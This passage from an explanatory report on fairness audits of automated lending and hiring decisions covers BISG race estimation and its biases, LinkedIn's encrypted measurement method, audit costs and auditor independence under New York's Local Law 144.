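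The audits with scores and logits compared the groups' average scores or logits, with separate limits, as a proxy for comparing decisions. If the lender approves everyone above 0.6, raising some applicants from 0.7 to 0.9 changes their group's average score without changing any approvals. So the 708 queries don't measure bias in the decisions themselves, which took 2,349 queries to audit.

Using fewer queries saves little when each one costs a fraction of a cent, but it helps more when each query must describe a real person whose group and repayment history the auditor knows.

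### Guessing race from names and addresses

To count decisions by group, an auditor needs to know each applicant's race or sex, but many organisations don't have this information. In Groves and colleagues' study, some clients told auditors that they didn't collect this data because it was sensitive, and wrongly concluded that their tools couldn't be biased.

New York's rules forbid auditors from filling gaps in demographic data with guesses, but auditors said the practice continues. One described a client who had no data on applicants' sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is roughly half male.

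A more careful method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from US census figures:

chance of a race ∝ share of people with the surname who are of that race × share of that race's population who live in the area

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black person is twice as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying each share by its relative likelihood gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. An auditor can then count the applicant in both groups, with a weight of 0.57 in the Black total and 0.43 in the White total.

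Even perfectly accurate race probabilities can hide discrimination. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants all share a surname and a neighbourhood, and BISG gives each of them a 50% chance of being Black. If a lender approves 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the White ones, an auditor using those probabilities counts 50 approvals out of 100 for each group and misses the 20-point gap. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) states that the usual estimate is biased unless race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, location and other recorded characteristics.

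Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG understated racial gaps in small-business loan approvals by 43% compared with a benchmark that was also an estimate, based on images. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the rounded gaps as 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 with the image-based estimates.

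According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG misclassified 15.1% of people in Florida voter data, and it often labels members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. Greenwald and colleagues conclude that regulating lenders by self-identified race would increase lending to Black borrowers but shift it towards affluent areas.

Rare names are another difficulty because the Census Bureau publishes racial breakdowns only for names that appear at least 100 times, so BISG relies on location for everyone else. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes using lists of names from each group and treating similar names alike. Coots and colleagues left 12,744 of 125,345 applicants (10.2%) without an estimated race in their audit of personal loans.

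According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), a correction called BIRDiE uses surname as an "instrument" for race. It assumes that a surname affects the decision only through race. This assumption would fail if a hiring model used the name itself.

### Measuring without a list of people's races

A file that records everyone's race creates risks of its own, since someone might leak it or use it to discriminate. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe how LinkedIn tries to avoid keeping one. About 6% of its US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey, so it uses BISG for the rest. Each measurement works as follows:

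1. One team calculates each member's race probabilities. It randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers, so that nobody can be certain what a particular member said.
2. The team responsible for the product encrypts its own data, such as members' scores.
3. The teams match their records using encrypted member numbers, which they then delete.
4. The first team adds up the encrypted scores, weighted by the race probabilities. The encryption allows this arithmetic without revealing any score.
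5. The product team decrypts only the totals for each group.

LinkedIn measured two ranking systems this way and found no statistically significant disparities. This is limited reassurance, because BISG tends to understate gaps and the encryption doesn't correct this. LinkedIn also leaves out residents of some states because of local privacy laws. In one test, every group's result was below 80% of the figure for all users, probably because the people LinkedIn could include differed from the rest. The method protects members' privacy, but the audit isn't independent because both teams work for LinkedIn.

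Auditors can make incomplete data less misleading at little cost. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes a reporting standard that uses only data the organisation already holds. Auditors would report, among other things, their rule for excluding small groups and which group fares worst.

### What audits cost

The price of an audit depends heavily on what the auditor does. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026), written for a company that sells these audits, advertises a Local Law 144 audit of one tool for $1,950 and estimates that complex audits by large firms cost in the low-to-mid five figures. The pymetrics code review, which went much deeper, cost $104,465.

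Staff time can be the main expense. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) reports that an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, although nobody ran technical tests on a model. At an assumed $50 an hour, that time would cost about $100,000. The paper also cites a 2021 European estimate, made before the AI Act became law, that certifying a system under the Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, or about 10% to 14% of its development cost.

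Poor publication also makes audits slow for outsiders to collect. Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six, spent hundreds of hours collecting New York's published audits.

None of these figures is the cost of a steering audit or a label check alone. The lender would need 100 hours to read the files of 100 recorded defaulters from each group, at half an hour per file. Finding out whether refused applicants would have repaid could cost more. If the lender approved 50 of them as an experiment and lost $2,000 on each of the 32 who defaulted, it would lose $64,000 before counting interest from the others. Paired tests of software can be far cheaper. Abdullah X's experiment with Chilean surnames cost $7.10.

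### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for access and income has reasons not to offend it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when their pay came from a common pool than when it came from the firms they audited. It also criticises the pymetrics review for letting the company help choose the questions.

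Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped develop the tool, worked for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144* notes that the law does not require auditors to have expertise. Groves and colleagues found that another department of the employer had done some early audits, and that some auditors also sold advice to the companies they audited. US law forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to their clients. One auditor defended close cooperation with clients, saying it improved their data and therefore the audit.

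A regulator is independent of the company and can demand its records, but this helps measure bias only while the regulator chooses to look for unequal outcomes. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that regulators' examinations had been the main reason lenders worked on compliance, though methods of testing for discrimination varied widely.

| Measurement | Access | Data about real people | Expertise | Cost | Independence |
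|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting decisions | Records of decisions | Each person's group | Basic statistics | Low if records exist; one advertised price is $1,950 | Possible if the organisation must release complete records |
| Counting errors | Records of decisions and later results | Group and true outcome | Statistics and knowledge of the field | High if the auditor must learn what happened to refused applicants | Weak if the organisation supplies the only labels |
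| Paired test | Black-box | None | Writing realistic applications | Often low for software | Strong if outsiders can use the system without permission |
| Checking records and labels | Outside-the-box | Full records and independent evidence | Knowledge of the field and its records | Mainly staff time | Weak if the organisation selects the records |
| Examining internals | White-box or de facto white-box | None for steering; group labels to test for proxies | Machine learning | Specialist time and computing | Weak unless the model is public or a regulator can demand it |
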